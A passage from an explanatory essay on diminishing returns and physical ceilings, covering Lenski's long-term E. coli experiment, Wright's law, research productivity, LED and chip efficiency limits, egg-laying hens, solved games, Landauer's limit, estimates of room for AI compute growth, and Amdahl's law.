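If the evolved cells multiply 150-fold while the ancestors multiply 50-fold, the evolved cells' relative fitness is the ratio of the natural logarithms, 5.01/3.91, or 1.28. The evolved cells went through 28 per cent more doublings in the same time.

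Lenski handed the experiment to Jeffrey Barrick at the University of Texas in 2022. Barrick has since brought it back to Michigan State University, where Lenski had run it from 1991 (MSU Today, *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU*). It restarted there at generation 82,000 in September 2025, according to *Return of the coli*, a post on the Long-Term Evolution Experiment's website.

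### The plateau that did not arrive

For years the bacteria's fitness seemed to be approaching a ceiling. Lenski and Michael Travisano had fitted a hyperbola, a curve that levels off toward a limit, to fitness over the first 10,000 generations. In *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007) wrote that the most consistent result of two decades of such experiments was that fitness reaches a plateau in a constant environment.

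Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski (2013) challenged this view in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations*. The power law fitted the data from 50,000 generations better than the hyperbola did. It also predicted later data better when they fitted both curves only to earlier data, such as the first 20,000 generations.

Those later data already existed when they chose the formulas, so the next 10,000 generations were a stricter test. The power law did better there too, though the bacteria gained even more than it predicted. Lenski and colleagues had made these gains easier to measure by competing the bacteria against a strain from generation 40,000 instead of the much weaker original ancestor. They could test nine of the 12 populations, and average fitness rose in all nine from generation 40,000 to 50,000 and again from 50,000 to 60,000. The probability of this happening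 by chance is less than one in ten million.

The average gain was 2.4 per cent in the first period and 2.7 per cent in the second, so improvement showed no sign of slowing. The power law predicted a slowdown of about 0.4 percentage points, which was too small to detect reliably. If the power law is wrong over these periods, it probably predicts too little improvement.

Three of the nine populations had evolved mutation rates about 100 times the ancestor's, and these were the fittest at every date tested. Another, Ara+1, was the least fit by at least 4 per cent. It also gained the least, though it should have been improving fastest if progress depended only on how far a population had already come. Lenski and colleagues suggest that its early mutations left it with a set of genes that could be improved in fewer ways.

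After about 31,000 generations, some of the bacteria in another population began to eat citrate, which is in the liquid but which *E. coli* normally can't use in these conditions. The flask became visibly cloudier with cells. The standard fitness test no longer works on this population, so the researchers left it out of the later averages, which therefore exclude the biggest single improvement in the experiment.

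### What slows the bacteria

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski derived their power law from a model based mainly on clonal interference and diminishing-returns epistasis. Clonal interference is competition between lineages. These bacteria don't exchange genes, so two helpful mutations in different cells can't combine, and one lineage usually displaces the other. Diminishing-returns epistasis means that a helpful mutation tends to help fitter strains less.

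A mutation with a smaller benefit adds less and is also less likely to spread. Most new mutations disappear by accident while they are rare, and the chance that a helpful one survives is roughly proportional to its advantage. Halving the advantage therefore halves both the gain and the chance of spreading, which cuts the rate of progress to about a quarter.

In the model, the advantage of new mutations falls as w^(−g), where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and g measures how quickly returns diminish. The proportional rate of improvement falls as w^(−2g), so fitness after time t is w = (1 + βt)^(1/(2g)). The constant β sets the pace of improvement and depends partly on competition between lineages. The fitted value of g is 5.2, so when the bacteria are 50 per cent fitter than their ancestor, a typical helpful mutation gives about an eighth of the advantage it would have given at the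 start, and improvement is about 70 times slower than it was then.

Part of the slowdown comes from the experiment's daily feeding cycle. Baake and colleagues point out that as the bacteria become fitter, they use up each day's glucose sooner, so a better strain has less time to outgrow the others. This effect alone would make fitness rise roughly as the square root of time, but the actual rise slows much more sharply.

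Couce, Limdi and colleagues measured the supply of improvements directly in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*. They inserted pieces of DNA at more than 100,000 places in the bacteria's genomes and used sequencing to track which mutants spread. In one population, 6.8 per cent of these insertions were helpful in the ancestor, 4.3 per cent in a descendant from generation 2,000 and 3.2 per cent in one from generation 15,000. The share of harmful insertions stayed at about 20 per cent.

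The helpful mutations were also mostly different each time. Only 5.9 per cent of the insertions that helped the ancestor still helped at generation 2,000, often because another mutation had already altered the same process in the cell. Most of the insertions that helped at generation 2,000 would have had no effect on the ancestor or harmed it. Each improvement therefore makes some later mutations unhelpful and others helpful, which helps explain why the supply of helpful mutations has shrunk without running out.

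The share of helpful insertions only halved, though, while the fitted power law implies that improvement had slowed nearly eightyfold by generation 15,000. Most of the slowdown must have another cause, probably that each helpful mutation brought a smaller benefit. Insertions also don't represent all mutations, because they usually break a gene, whereas many later improvements probably came from subtler changes.

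The review *Epistasis and evolution* reports similar slowdowns in yeast and in viruses that infect bacteria. Wiser (2015) found power-law gains in both the simplest and the most complex environments of Avida, a system of self-copying computer programs that mutate and compete. So the pattern doesn't seem to depend on the biochemistry of *E. coli*.

### Objections to the power law

In *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics*, Benjamin Good and Michael Desai simulated several models and found that very different ones could reproduce the fitness curve. In one, mutations don't affect each other, and the bacteria use up a finite stock of beneficial ones, which implies a ceiling on fitness.

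The number of mutations was harder to reproduce with a model. By generation 40,000, a typical cell had accumulated about 60, and Good and Desai estimated that fewer than 30 had no effect on fitness. Roughly half of all the mutations arrived after generation 10,000, when improvement had already slowed greatly. These counts ruled out the simple finite-stock model. They also counted against the model in the exact form that Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski had proposed, which came close to matching them only if more than a quarter of all point mutations raised fitness by over 1 per cent. A version that capped the size of the largest benefits was more plausible.

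Good and Desai got an equally good fit by treating the first 10,000 generations as a separate period of rapid adjustment. After that, fitness in their model rises at a constant rate, with about one new mutation per thousand generations. If this is right, improvement became much harder early on and then stopped getting harder, which would be consistent with the steady gains up to generation 60,000. More elaborate models with a finite stock of possible improvements can also match both sets of data, so the bacteria's fitness may still have a distant upper limit.

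In *The stagnation paradox* (2021), the biologist Hanna Kokko raised a separate problem about what the fitness measure means. She noted that Wikipedia described the populations at generation 20,000 as growing about 70 per cent faster than the ancestor. But the article it cited said that the evolved populations yielded fewer, though larger, cells than the ancestor when researchers grew the two separately.

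One of Kokko's examples shows how a strain can win without the population growing. A flask that can hold only two million cells starts with a million each of an evolved strain and its ancestor. The evolved strain rises to 1,259,260 and the ancestor falls to 740,740, which Kokko counts as a 70 per cent advantage, but the total is still two million. Once the ancestor has gone, each evolved cell leaves one descendant on average, just as the ancestors did before the evolved strain appeared. The bacteria in Lenski's flasks have become better competitors, but a manufacturer who wanted the most cells per gram of sugar would have done better with the ancestor.

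The ratio could also mislead. An evolved strain that makes fewer cells from the same glucose leaves less for the ancestor, which then goes through fewer doublings. That lowers the ratio's denominator and raises the evolved strain's score. Fink and Manhart constructed a hypothetical case in which fitness per generation keeps rising for this reason after the advantage per daily cycle has levelled off. They then recalculated the real results both ways. The long-term trend was the same, so the finding of continued improvement does not depend on which of these two measures is used. But the two measures gave different rankings of the 12 populations at almost every date, and a different fittest population overall.

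### Wright's law

Each flask has received about the same number of new cells every day since 1988, so the effort has been constant and the slowdown is easy to see over time. Engineers can vary their effort, and the best-known regularity in engineering does not include time as a variable.

The American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found in *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936) that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law is the general claim that cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative output, though the percentage varies between products. If the first unit costs C, the nth unit costs C × n^(−b), where b is 0.322 for a 20 per cent fall.

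If the first aeroplane takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. The thousandth takes about 10,800 hours and the two-thousandth about 8,700. The factory cut the first 20,000 hours per aeroplane by building one more, but after the thousandth it has to build another thousand to cut about 2,100. Halving the hours per aeroplane always requires cumulative output to grow about 8.6-fold.

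This slowdown can be invisible on a chart of cost over time. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts cost by 20 per cent, and output doubles every two years, cost keeps falling by 20 per cent every two years. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies by predicting later costs from earlier ones. Wright's law did best, but a formula with a constant percentage fall per year was close behind, because output in most of these industries had grown exponentially.

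It is therefore hard to tell whether experience lowers costs or costs fall for some other reason. Falling prices increase sales, so lower costs can also lead to more production. Wright's law can forecast costs well even if building more aeroplanes is only part of the reason they get cheaper.

### Why interdependent parts slow improvement

James McNerney, Doyne Farmer and colleagues (2011) showed in *Role of design complexity in technology improvement* how a curve like Wright's could come from blind search. They modeled a product as a set of parts, each with its own cost. In each attempt, a simulated designer picks a part at random and gives new random costs to it and every part that depends on it. The designer keeps the changes if they lower the combined cost and otherwise discards them.

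When changing any part affects d parts in total, including itself, cost eventually falls as t^(−1/(γd)), where t is the number of attempts. The constant γ reflects how rare cheap versions of a single part are. With γ equal to 1, the model gives these results:

| Parts affected by each change | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many |
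| 2 | 29% | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times as many |
| 10 | 7% | 1,024 times as many |

The exponent comes from the probability that several parts are cheap at once. With one part, halving the cost makes the next improvement half as likely. With three parts, halving the cost makes it an eighth as likely, because all three new costs have to be low together. If some parts have more connections than others, the part that is hardest to improve eventually determines how fast the whole product improves.

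McNerney and colleagues derived Wright's law from this result by assuming that the number of attempts grows in proportion to output. The 21 per cent fall for three parts is close to Wright's figure for aeroplanes, but this is poor evidence for the model because other combinations of γ and d give the same slope. Real engineers also don't search blindly. The model has no cost floor because it allows parts that cost almost nothing. If every part had a minimum cost above zero, progress under the same search would slow and costs would then level off. Like the bacterial models, this model explains why improvement gets harder but can't establish whether improvement has a limit.

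### Do technologies follow S-curves?

Many managers expect a technology to follow an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it matures. They expect a newer technology to start out worse, overtake the old one once and stay ahead. On this view, they should switch to the newer technology when the old one's progress levels off.

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis (2005) tested the S-curve idea in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, using 14 technologies from four markets: computer memory, monitors, desktop printers and data transfer. A single S-curve described them poorly. Performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump, and some technologies jumped sharply again after they appeared to have matured. The curves of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes never crossed.

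Some of the flat periods may come from how researchers record performance, because the best product on sale can't improve between launches even if laboratories are making steady progress. The sample is also small and leans heavily towards electronics. Still, a company that abandoned one of these technologies whenever progress stalled would often have missed a later jump. McNerney's model produces similar stalls when a few hard-to-improve parts hold back the rest, since random search can take a long time to improve them.

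### More researchers for each gain

The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) argued in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the industry kept up this pace only by spending far more on research. They divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers to estimate the effective number of researchers. By this estimate, each doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

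"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity as the percentage growth in performance divided by the effective number of researchers. Research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year for chips and about 5 per cent a year for the yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat. At 5 per cent a year, it halves about every 14 years. The paper studies single products partly to answer an earlier objection that research might be just as productive as ever but spread over a growing number of products.

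Critics have questioned the use of percentages to measure research productivity. Thomas Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argued that productivity in the wider economy rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If that is normal, percentage growth per researcher will fall even when each researcher contributes as much as before. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, so doubling that number added 2,300, while doubling the number on a chip with a billion transistors adds a billion. Research productivity in chips has therefore risen enormously if it is measured by transistors added.

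For crops, it matters less whether gains are measured as amounts or as percentages. American maize yields have risen by roughly two bushels per acre each year since the 1950s, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. Research spending on seeds rose several-fold over much of that period, so each researcher contributed less by either measure.

The count of researchers is also open to question. Chip companies also pay for work on speed and power consumption, and seed companies for work on pest resistance, so not all of the extra spending went on density or yield. Rival companies often duplicate each other's research, which lowers output per researcher even if good ideas are no harder to find. But Bloom and colleagues tried both a narrow and a broad definition of crop research, and research productivity fell under both. Alexey Guzey and colleagues (2021) mainly criticized the study's figures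 for the whole economy, which rely on a productivity statistic that reflects much besides innovation. The exact rate of decline is therefore uncertain, but there is strong evidence that chips and crops needed growing research effort to keep up their percentage gains.

### A limit and a rising price

Further effort achieves nothing at a limit, but it still works when only the price of improvement is rising. The bacteria show how steep the rise can be without any limit. If the power law fitted to the first 50,000 generations holds indefinitely, they will reach these levels of fitness relative to their ancestor:

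| Relative fitness | Generations | Years of daily transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13,700 | 6 |
| 2.0 | 286,000 | 118 |
| 2.5 | 3 million | 1,240 |
| 3.0 | 20 million | 8,400 |

Natural selection can continue even as improvements become harder to find, because nobody has to decide whether the next gain is worth the wait. Companies do have to decide, and chip makers kept funding an 18-fold increase in research because a growing market made each doubling of chip density worth the money. If the market had been stagnant, they might have stopped at a density far below what was physically possible.

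The work needed to find an improvement also depends on how people search. A simulation that rejects bad designs before anyone builds them reduces the work per attempt, and software that can do research by itself could do the same on a larger scale. This can restart progress that had come to require too much work, but it can't take a product past a physical limit.

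## Physical ceilings and how far away they are

An old-fashioned light bulb heats a tungsten filament until it glows, and a hotter filament gives more light per watt. Tungsten melts at about 3,400°C, which limited how far filament lamps could improve. Light-emitting diodes (LEDs) have no filament, and the best on sale give about 16 times as much light per watt as a filament lamp of 1990. Tungsten's melting point was a ceiling for one design, and engineers can escape that kind of ceiling by changing the design. Other ceilings come from physics or logic and hold for every possible design.

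### Lamps

Luminous efficacy is the amount of light a lamp gives per unit of power, in lumens per watt. The lumen measures light by how bright it looks to people, so infrared and ultraviolet don't count. Human eyes are most sensitive to green light at 555 nanometres, and a lamp that turned all its power into that colour would give 683 lumens per watt. No lamp can do better, because every other colour looks dimmer at the same power. A perfectly efficient red laser at 633 nanometres, for example, would give only 160 lumens per watt.

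White light has to include reds and blues, which the eye sees poorly, so its maximum is lower. Murphy (2013), in *Maximum Spectral Luminous Efficacy of White Light*, puts it between 250 and 370 lumens per watt, depending on how much of the red and blue ends of the spectrum the lamp leaves out. Leaving out too much makes colours look wrong, so this physical ceiling depends partly on what people will accept as white. A lamp that mixes a few narrow bands of colour can do slightly better. The US Department of Energy's *2022 Solid-State Lighting* (2022) gives a maximum of about 414 lumens per watt for a white lamp with no losses and reasonable colour.

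The older figures in the table below are estimates by the economist William Nordhaus, which HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* reprints.

| Light source | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Candle made from whale wax | 0.10 |
| Filament lamp, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Filament lamp, 1990 | 14.2 |
| Ideal glowing body at the best temperature | 96 |
| Philips household LED bulb, 2025 | 210 |
| Cree LED for indoor lighting, 2026 | 227 |
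| White light with no losses | 250 to 414 |
| Green light with no losses | 683 |

A filament wastes most of its power as infrared. Murphy calculated that only 6 per cent of the radiation from an ideal glowing body at 2,800 kelvin is visible. The most efficient temperature is 6,640 kelvin, which is hotter than the surface of the sun and would melt any filament. A century of work on filament lamps therefore brought roughly a fivefold gain and left little room for improvement.

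An LED passes current through a semiconductor that emits a narrow band of colour, with very little infrared. Most white LEDs are blue LEDs coated with phosphors that turn some of the blue light into green, yellow and red. Cree LED's *J Series® 2835 LEDs* lists the component in the table, and LED professional's *New High-Efficiency LEDs for Indoor Commercial Lighting* (2026) covered that component in August. A complete bulb loses some light in its electronics and casing, but Signify (2025), which makes Philips bulbs, was already selling one that gave 840 lumens from 4 watts.

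Forecasts of the phosphor design's ceiling have been less reliable than the physics of white light. The US Department of Energy's *R&D Challenges*, an archived web page from about 2012, put the maximum for an LED component at about 250 lumens per watt and forecast that the industry would reach it by about 2020. Cree reached 303 in a laboratory in 2014, according to tED magazine's *Cree First to Break 300 Lumens-Per-Watt Barrier* (2014), yet the Cree product of 2026 is still below 250. This is partly because LEDs are more efficient at low current, so the figure depends on the current the maker chooses. In 2022 the department still gave 250 as a practical limit for phosphor LEDs at a standard current. *Lighting Systems based on LEDs* (Zissis and Canale, 2019) gave about 265 for a warm white phosphor.

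Lamps that mix light from red, green, blue and amber LEDs, with no phosphor, might eventually reach about 330 lumens per watt. In 2020 they reached only 138, because green and amber LEDs are inefficient, while phosphor LEDs reached 185 under the same test conditions. Cost limited the efficiency of ordinary bulbs more than either design did. A bulb chosen by the US Department of Energy to represent good products gave 81 lumens per watt, although the best components available in 2020 would have allowed about 133. Makers of cheap bulbs use fewer LEDs and run them harder, which wastes power.

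Lamps are now more than 2,000 times as efficient as candles. Cree has reached 227 lumens per watt, and the theoretical maximum for white light is less than twice that. Few other technologies are this close to a limit that physicists can calculate.

### Why processors stopped getting faster clocks

A processor's clock signal times its operations, so a faster clock lets the same circuits do more each second. Intel's fastest chips went from 100 megahertz in 1994 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a 38-fold rise. Twenty years later its fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, only 1.6 times as fast.

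The problem was heat. A processor consists of transistors, tiny switches whose power use is roughly proportional to C × V² × f. Here C is the capacitance, which determines how much charge each switch takes, V is the voltage and f is the number of times the transistor switches per second. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in proportion. Suppose both fall to 0.7 of their old values:

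- Capacitance falls to 0.7, V² falls to 0.49, and the clock can run 1/0.7 times as fast.
- Power per transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.49 / 0.7 = 0.49.
- The area of the transistor also falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

If the dimensions and voltage of a chip's transistors are all cut by 30 per cent, the same area holds twice as many transistors and they can run 43 per cent faster, but the chip gives off no more heat per square millimetre. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, and for about thirty years it let them raise clock speeds with little extra heat.

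It ended when chip makers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor that switches on at a lower voltage leaks more current when it is off. At room temperature, each 60-millivolt cut in the switching threshold can raise the leakage as much as tenfold. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite evidence that leakage grew from about 0.01 per cent of switching power in chips with 1-micrometre features to about 10 per cent at 100 nanometres, roughly the size Intel had reached by 2004. If the voltage stays fixed in the example above, each transistor uses as much power as before in half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. If the clock speed also stays fixed, the heat per square millimetre still rises by 43 per cent.

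The clock speeds of 2004 were close to the most that silicon transistors could do with ordinary cooling at a price buyers would pay. The physical maximum is higher, since hobbyists have run desktop chips at more than 9 gigahertz by cooling them with liquid helium. New transistor shapes later cut leakage by several orders of magnitude, but clock speeds never returned to their earlier rate of growth.

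From 2005, chip makers used the extra transistors to put two or more complete processors, called cores, on each desktop chip. They also built more chips for particular kinds of work. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, runs at 1.83 gigahertz, less than half the speed of Intel's 2004 chip. But its 80 billion transistors can carry out about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 540,000 in each tick of the clock. Ho and colleagues explain that such chips save energy by having many arithmetic units share the same control circuits, but this makes them good at fewer tasks.

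Computation per joule has also kept rising, though more slowly. It doubled about every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and about every 2.7 years afterwards. Clock speed nearly stalled, but chips kept improving at the work people bought them for.

### One egg a day

A hen takes about 24 to 26 hours to form an egg and has only one working oviduct, so she can lay at most about one egg a day. No breeder has found a way round this limit, which is similar to the lower limit of zero on oil content in the low-oil maize.

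In 1955 the poultry geneticist Gordon Dickerson suggested that egg production might be reaching a selection limit. Hill explains that this was partly because the gains in breeders' flocks were not showing up on commercial farms. Other researchers kept unselected flocks descended from the commercial birds of 1950 and later compared them with commercial hens of 1993. The unselected hens laid on 56.9 per cent of days and the 1993 hens on 73.4 per cent. The 1993 hens also started laying at 155 days old instead of 183, and their eggs weighed 63.6 grams instead of 56.5.

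Together, these changes raised each hen's output by 44 per cent, from 34.2 to 49.3 grams of egg a day. The hens' weight at 18 weeks hardly changed. A kilogram of eggs took about 3.1 kilograms of feed in the old flock and 2.3 in the new one. Farmers' results were a poor guide to how much useful variation the breeders had left, although Dickerson's worry was reasonable in 1955.

At her peak, a young hen already lays close to one egg a day, but her rate falls as she ages. Breeders could therefore gain more by slowing the decline than by raising the peak. German tests from 1975 to 1999 showed large gains in egg output, mainly because hens kept up their laying rate for longer. Commercial white hens now lay on about 95 per cent of days at their peak, and breeding companies aim for 500 eggs by the age of 100 weeks. A hen that starts laying at 20 weeks has 560 days to reach that target, so she must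 lay on about 89 per cent of them.

At 95 per cent, the peak rate can rise by only about a twentieth before it reaches one egg a day. If hens laid at 95 per cent for a year and farmers then replaced them, each would produce about 347 eggs. Keeping hens in lay for longer raises the total per hen, and farmers then need to rear fewer young birds. The one-a-day maximum does not limit how long hens can keep laying, but ageing, shell quality and the hens' health may.

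### Solved and unsolved games

Draughts (American checkers) has a true end point. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to examine individually, so the team worked out the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start until the lines of play needed for the proof reached positions with known results. Their program, Chinook, can play from the opening position without losing.

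The proof means that no later program can get a better result than Chinook against a perfect opponent. A programmer could still make one that answers faster, uses less memory or beats people more often. For example, when several moves all lead to a draw with perfect play, the program could choose one that sets a trap most people miss.

Chess is a finite game, so it also has a best possible result, but nobody has proved what that result is. Chess has about 10⁴⁴ legal positions, more than 10²³ times as many as draughts. The leading open-source program, Stockfish, keeps improving. Its developers measure gains in Elo points, a scale on which a lead of 46 points means an expected score of about 57 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. They also compare versions by playing each opening twice with the colours swapped and counting how many of these pairs each version wins.

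| New version | Elo gain over the previous version | Pairs of games won for each pair lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | up to 50 | up to 12 |
| Stockfish 17 | up to 46 | up to 4.5 |
| Stockfish 18 | up to 46 | 4 |
| Stockfish 19 | up to 44 | more than 3 |

Stockfish's gains depend heavily on the test, although they look almost constant. SCCT (2026), a hobbyist competition that used what its organiser calls strong openings, rated Stockfish 18 at 3803 and Stockfish 17 at 3800, each give or take 5 points. That difference is too small to tell the two versions apart. Each version drew 73 per cent of its games against the field.

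Draws hide differences in skill. If chess is a draw with perfect play, two very strong programs that start from a balanced position will usually draw even if one calculates much further ahead. Testers often get round this by choosing openings that favour one side. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Stockfish 18 played 27,000 games against nine other programs, and White won 32 per cent of them while Black won only 6 per cent. This large gap suggests that the openings favoured White. Even so, 62 per cent of the games were draws, and Stockfish lost only 5 per cent.

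The draw rates are consistent with programs getting near-perfect results from ordinary openings, but they don't prove it, because two programs with the same blind spot will also draw. Even if results from ordinary openings can't improve much, the programs could still get better at saving difficult positions, which is closer to what the lopsided openings test.

### The least energy that computing needs

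Computing has a calculable limit too, at least for machines that erase information. The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer derived it in 1961, building on John von Neumann's ideas about entropy in computation, as *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020) recounts. A bit of memory can be in either of two states, 0 or 1. To erase it, a machine has to put it into one known state whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, so the memory's entropy falls, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much. The machine does this by giving off heat, and the minimum amount per bit is

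E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 kelvin, a little above room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Combining two bits into one also loses information and has a minimum cost for the same reason.

Random heat would constantly flip a switch that stored a bit with only kT ln 2 of energy, and Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times as much. Today's chips lose nearly all of that energy as heat each time they switch, and they also use a lot of energy to charge the wires between transistors. Their central estimate, which accounts for both uses of energy, is that chips of the present kind can become about 207 times as efficient as the H100, with a margin of roughly fivefold either way. At one doubling every 2.7 years,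 a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years.

Landauer's limit may apply only to computing that erases information. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run each step backwards, so it would not have to erase anything. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) states that such computations have no known minimum energy in classical physics. It also describes a small practical step in this direction in Piledriver, a 2012 processor whose clock circuit recycled some of its energy and reduced the chip's consumption by 24 per cent. A fully reversible processor would need a very different design, and Ho and colleagues leave it out of their estimate.

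### How much room AI has left

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research group calls a rough note, applies this kind of reasoning to AI as a whole. It measures progress in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. If a new training method gets the same result with a tenth of the computation, effective compute has risen tenfold. These are the note's estimates of the room left:

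| Source of improvement | Room left, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | about 12 |
| Chip technology | about 6 |
| Chip production, with energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| Chip production, with all the sun's energy | about 14 |

The improvements multiply, so their orders of magnitude add up to about 23 with energy from Earth or 32 with the whole output of the sun.

The software figure starts from the human brain. Forethought takes a human lifetime of learning to involve 10²⁴ operations and assumes that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10²⁹. If each of the model's computations were as useful as one of the brain's, the brain would be 100,000 times as efficient at learning, which is 5 orders of magnitude. Forethought then adds 4 to 10 more, because people spend little of their lives on focused study and because evolution, a blind search, may not have found the best way to learn.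 The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

Forethought projected the figure for GPT-6 by assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If training took 10²⁷ operations instead, the room left would fall from 12 orders of magnitude to 10, even though the ultimate limits of software would be the same. A large model also learns more than one person does, including dozens of languages and much of medicine, law and programming, and accounting for this would narrow the gap. The estimate of 10²⁴ operations for the brain is uncertain too. It corresponds to 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 30 years, but estimates of the brain's speed differ by several orders of magnitude. The estimate also leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before any learning began.

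The evidence for the extra 4 to 10 orders of magnitude is weaker still. Brains show that efficient learning is possible, but no known system learns thousands of times more efficiently than a brain, let alone billions. No law like Landauer's sets a minimum amount of computation for learning. Forethought's reasons for expecting more room are plausible, but the figure of 12 is a judgement and could be several orders of magnitude too high or too low.

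For chips, Forethought divides Landauer's limit by 10, assuming that an 8-bit operation has to erase about 10 bits. This gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above its figure of 10¹³ for current chips. Ho and colleagues' figures make this look generous. They estimate that even an efficient chip would switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for a 4-bit operation, and an 8-bit operation needs about four times as many. Together with the extra factor of 10 to 100 for reliability, this reduces the room for improvement from 6.5 orders of magnitude to between 1.4 and 4.4. But their figures are for the present kind of silicon chip, while Forethought's estimate covers any technology that still erases bits. A machine that recovered the energy stored in its switches could avoid much of the extra energy use that reliability requires.

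The production estimate is based on energy. When Forethought wrote, AI chips used perhaps 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. Forethought supposes that this share could rise 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply 3,000-fold. Together these give a factor of 300,000, or a little over 5 orders of magnitude. Three thousand times the world's present energy use is more than half of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Physics may allow that, but people also need sunlight for crops, and capturing so much of it would affect the climate. Capturing the sun's whole output would add another 9 orders of magnitude and require building on the scale of the solar system.

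A much more cautious sum still leaves room for effective compute to grow by 9 orders of magnitude, or a billionfold: 5 for matching the brain, 2 for present chip technology and 2 for a larger share of existing electricity. This would not make a model a billion times as useful, because effective compute is an input. Forethought also warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches a physical limit.

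### Growth cannot continue at this rate for ever

The economist Robin Hanson and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, have applied similar arithmetic to the whole economy. Suppose it grows by 2 per cent a year, which doubles it about every 35 years. In Karnofsky's example this goes on for 8,200 years:

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

Our galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's world economy. People could not even use the whole galaxy by then, because it is about 100,000 light-years across and nothing travels faster than light.

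Economic value can grow without using more matter. A better novel needn't use more paper, and software can improve without using more electricity. This makes it hard to name a maximum for the economy, but it doesn't mean 2 per cent growth could continue indefinitely. The value people get from each atom would eventually have to exceed everything the world now produces in a year, then double again in another 35 years. Slowing growth to 1 per cent a year would only delay this, with the economy reaching the same size after about 16,300 years.

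The argument rules out growth at a constant percentage rate over thousands of years, but not endless improvement. If the economy grew each year by a fixed amount equal to 2 per cent of its present size, it would be only 165 times as large after 8,200 years, and it could go on growing. The power law that fits Lenski's bacteria also has no maximum, although its percentage gains shrink towards zero. The arithmetic does not give a date for the slowdown, which could come in 50 years or in 5,000.

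### When a ceiling affects a decision

Suppose a company is deciding whether to spend three years on a chip that does twice as much computation per joule. Ho and colleagues' central estimate leaves room for a 207-fold gain, and Forethought's leaves room for about 3 million-fold. Either estimate allows the next doubling, so the decision depends on what the work will cost and what customers will pay. At the recent pace, it would take 58 years to reach Forethought's ceiling. At 5 per cent interest, a dollar received then is worth about 6 cents today, so the ceiling would have little effect on the decision even if the company cares about the distant future. Faster research could mean reaching the ceiling sooner, but the ceiling would still not be relevant to this chip.

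An AI chip costs much more to buy than to power. Ho and colleagues calculated that running an H100 at full power for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity, while the chip sold for $30,000. A 20 per cent price cut would have saved a buyer in 2023 more money than a chip that used no power. The energy limit would matter more if chips became much cheaper and electricity did not.

Lamp makers have less room for improvement. Going from Cree's 227 lumens per watt to the 250 that the US Department of Energy considers practical for phosphor LEDs would be a gain of 10 per cent. A company that wants a 30 per cent gain needs about 295 lumens per watt, so it has a reason to work now on efficient green and amber LEDs for lamps that mix colours, even though such lamps have so far performed worse than phosphor LEDs.

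## When other inputs become the bottleneck

A product can be far from any physical limit and still not be worth improving, because its usefulness also depends on the things people use with it. A bakery gains little from a faster oven if its baker can't shape loaves any faster. The baker is a bottleneck, an input that has not improved and so limits the benefit of improving the others. Nitrogen-poor soil was probably a bottleneck for the high-protein maize in Illinois, which gained protein faster once the breeders added fertiliser.

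### Amdahl's law

The standard formula for bottlenecks comes from computing. Gene Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued against relying on machines that divide a job among many processors. Some steps have to wait for the results of others, so extra processors don't speed them up. Amdahl's law, the formula that grew out of this argument, covers any improvement to part of a job. If engineers make a share p of the job run k times as fast, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

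1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

However large k becomes, this never exceeds 1/(1 − p). For a job that takes 100 minutes, with p equal to 0.9, the formula gives these results:

| Speed-up of the 90-minute part | Time for the whole job | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
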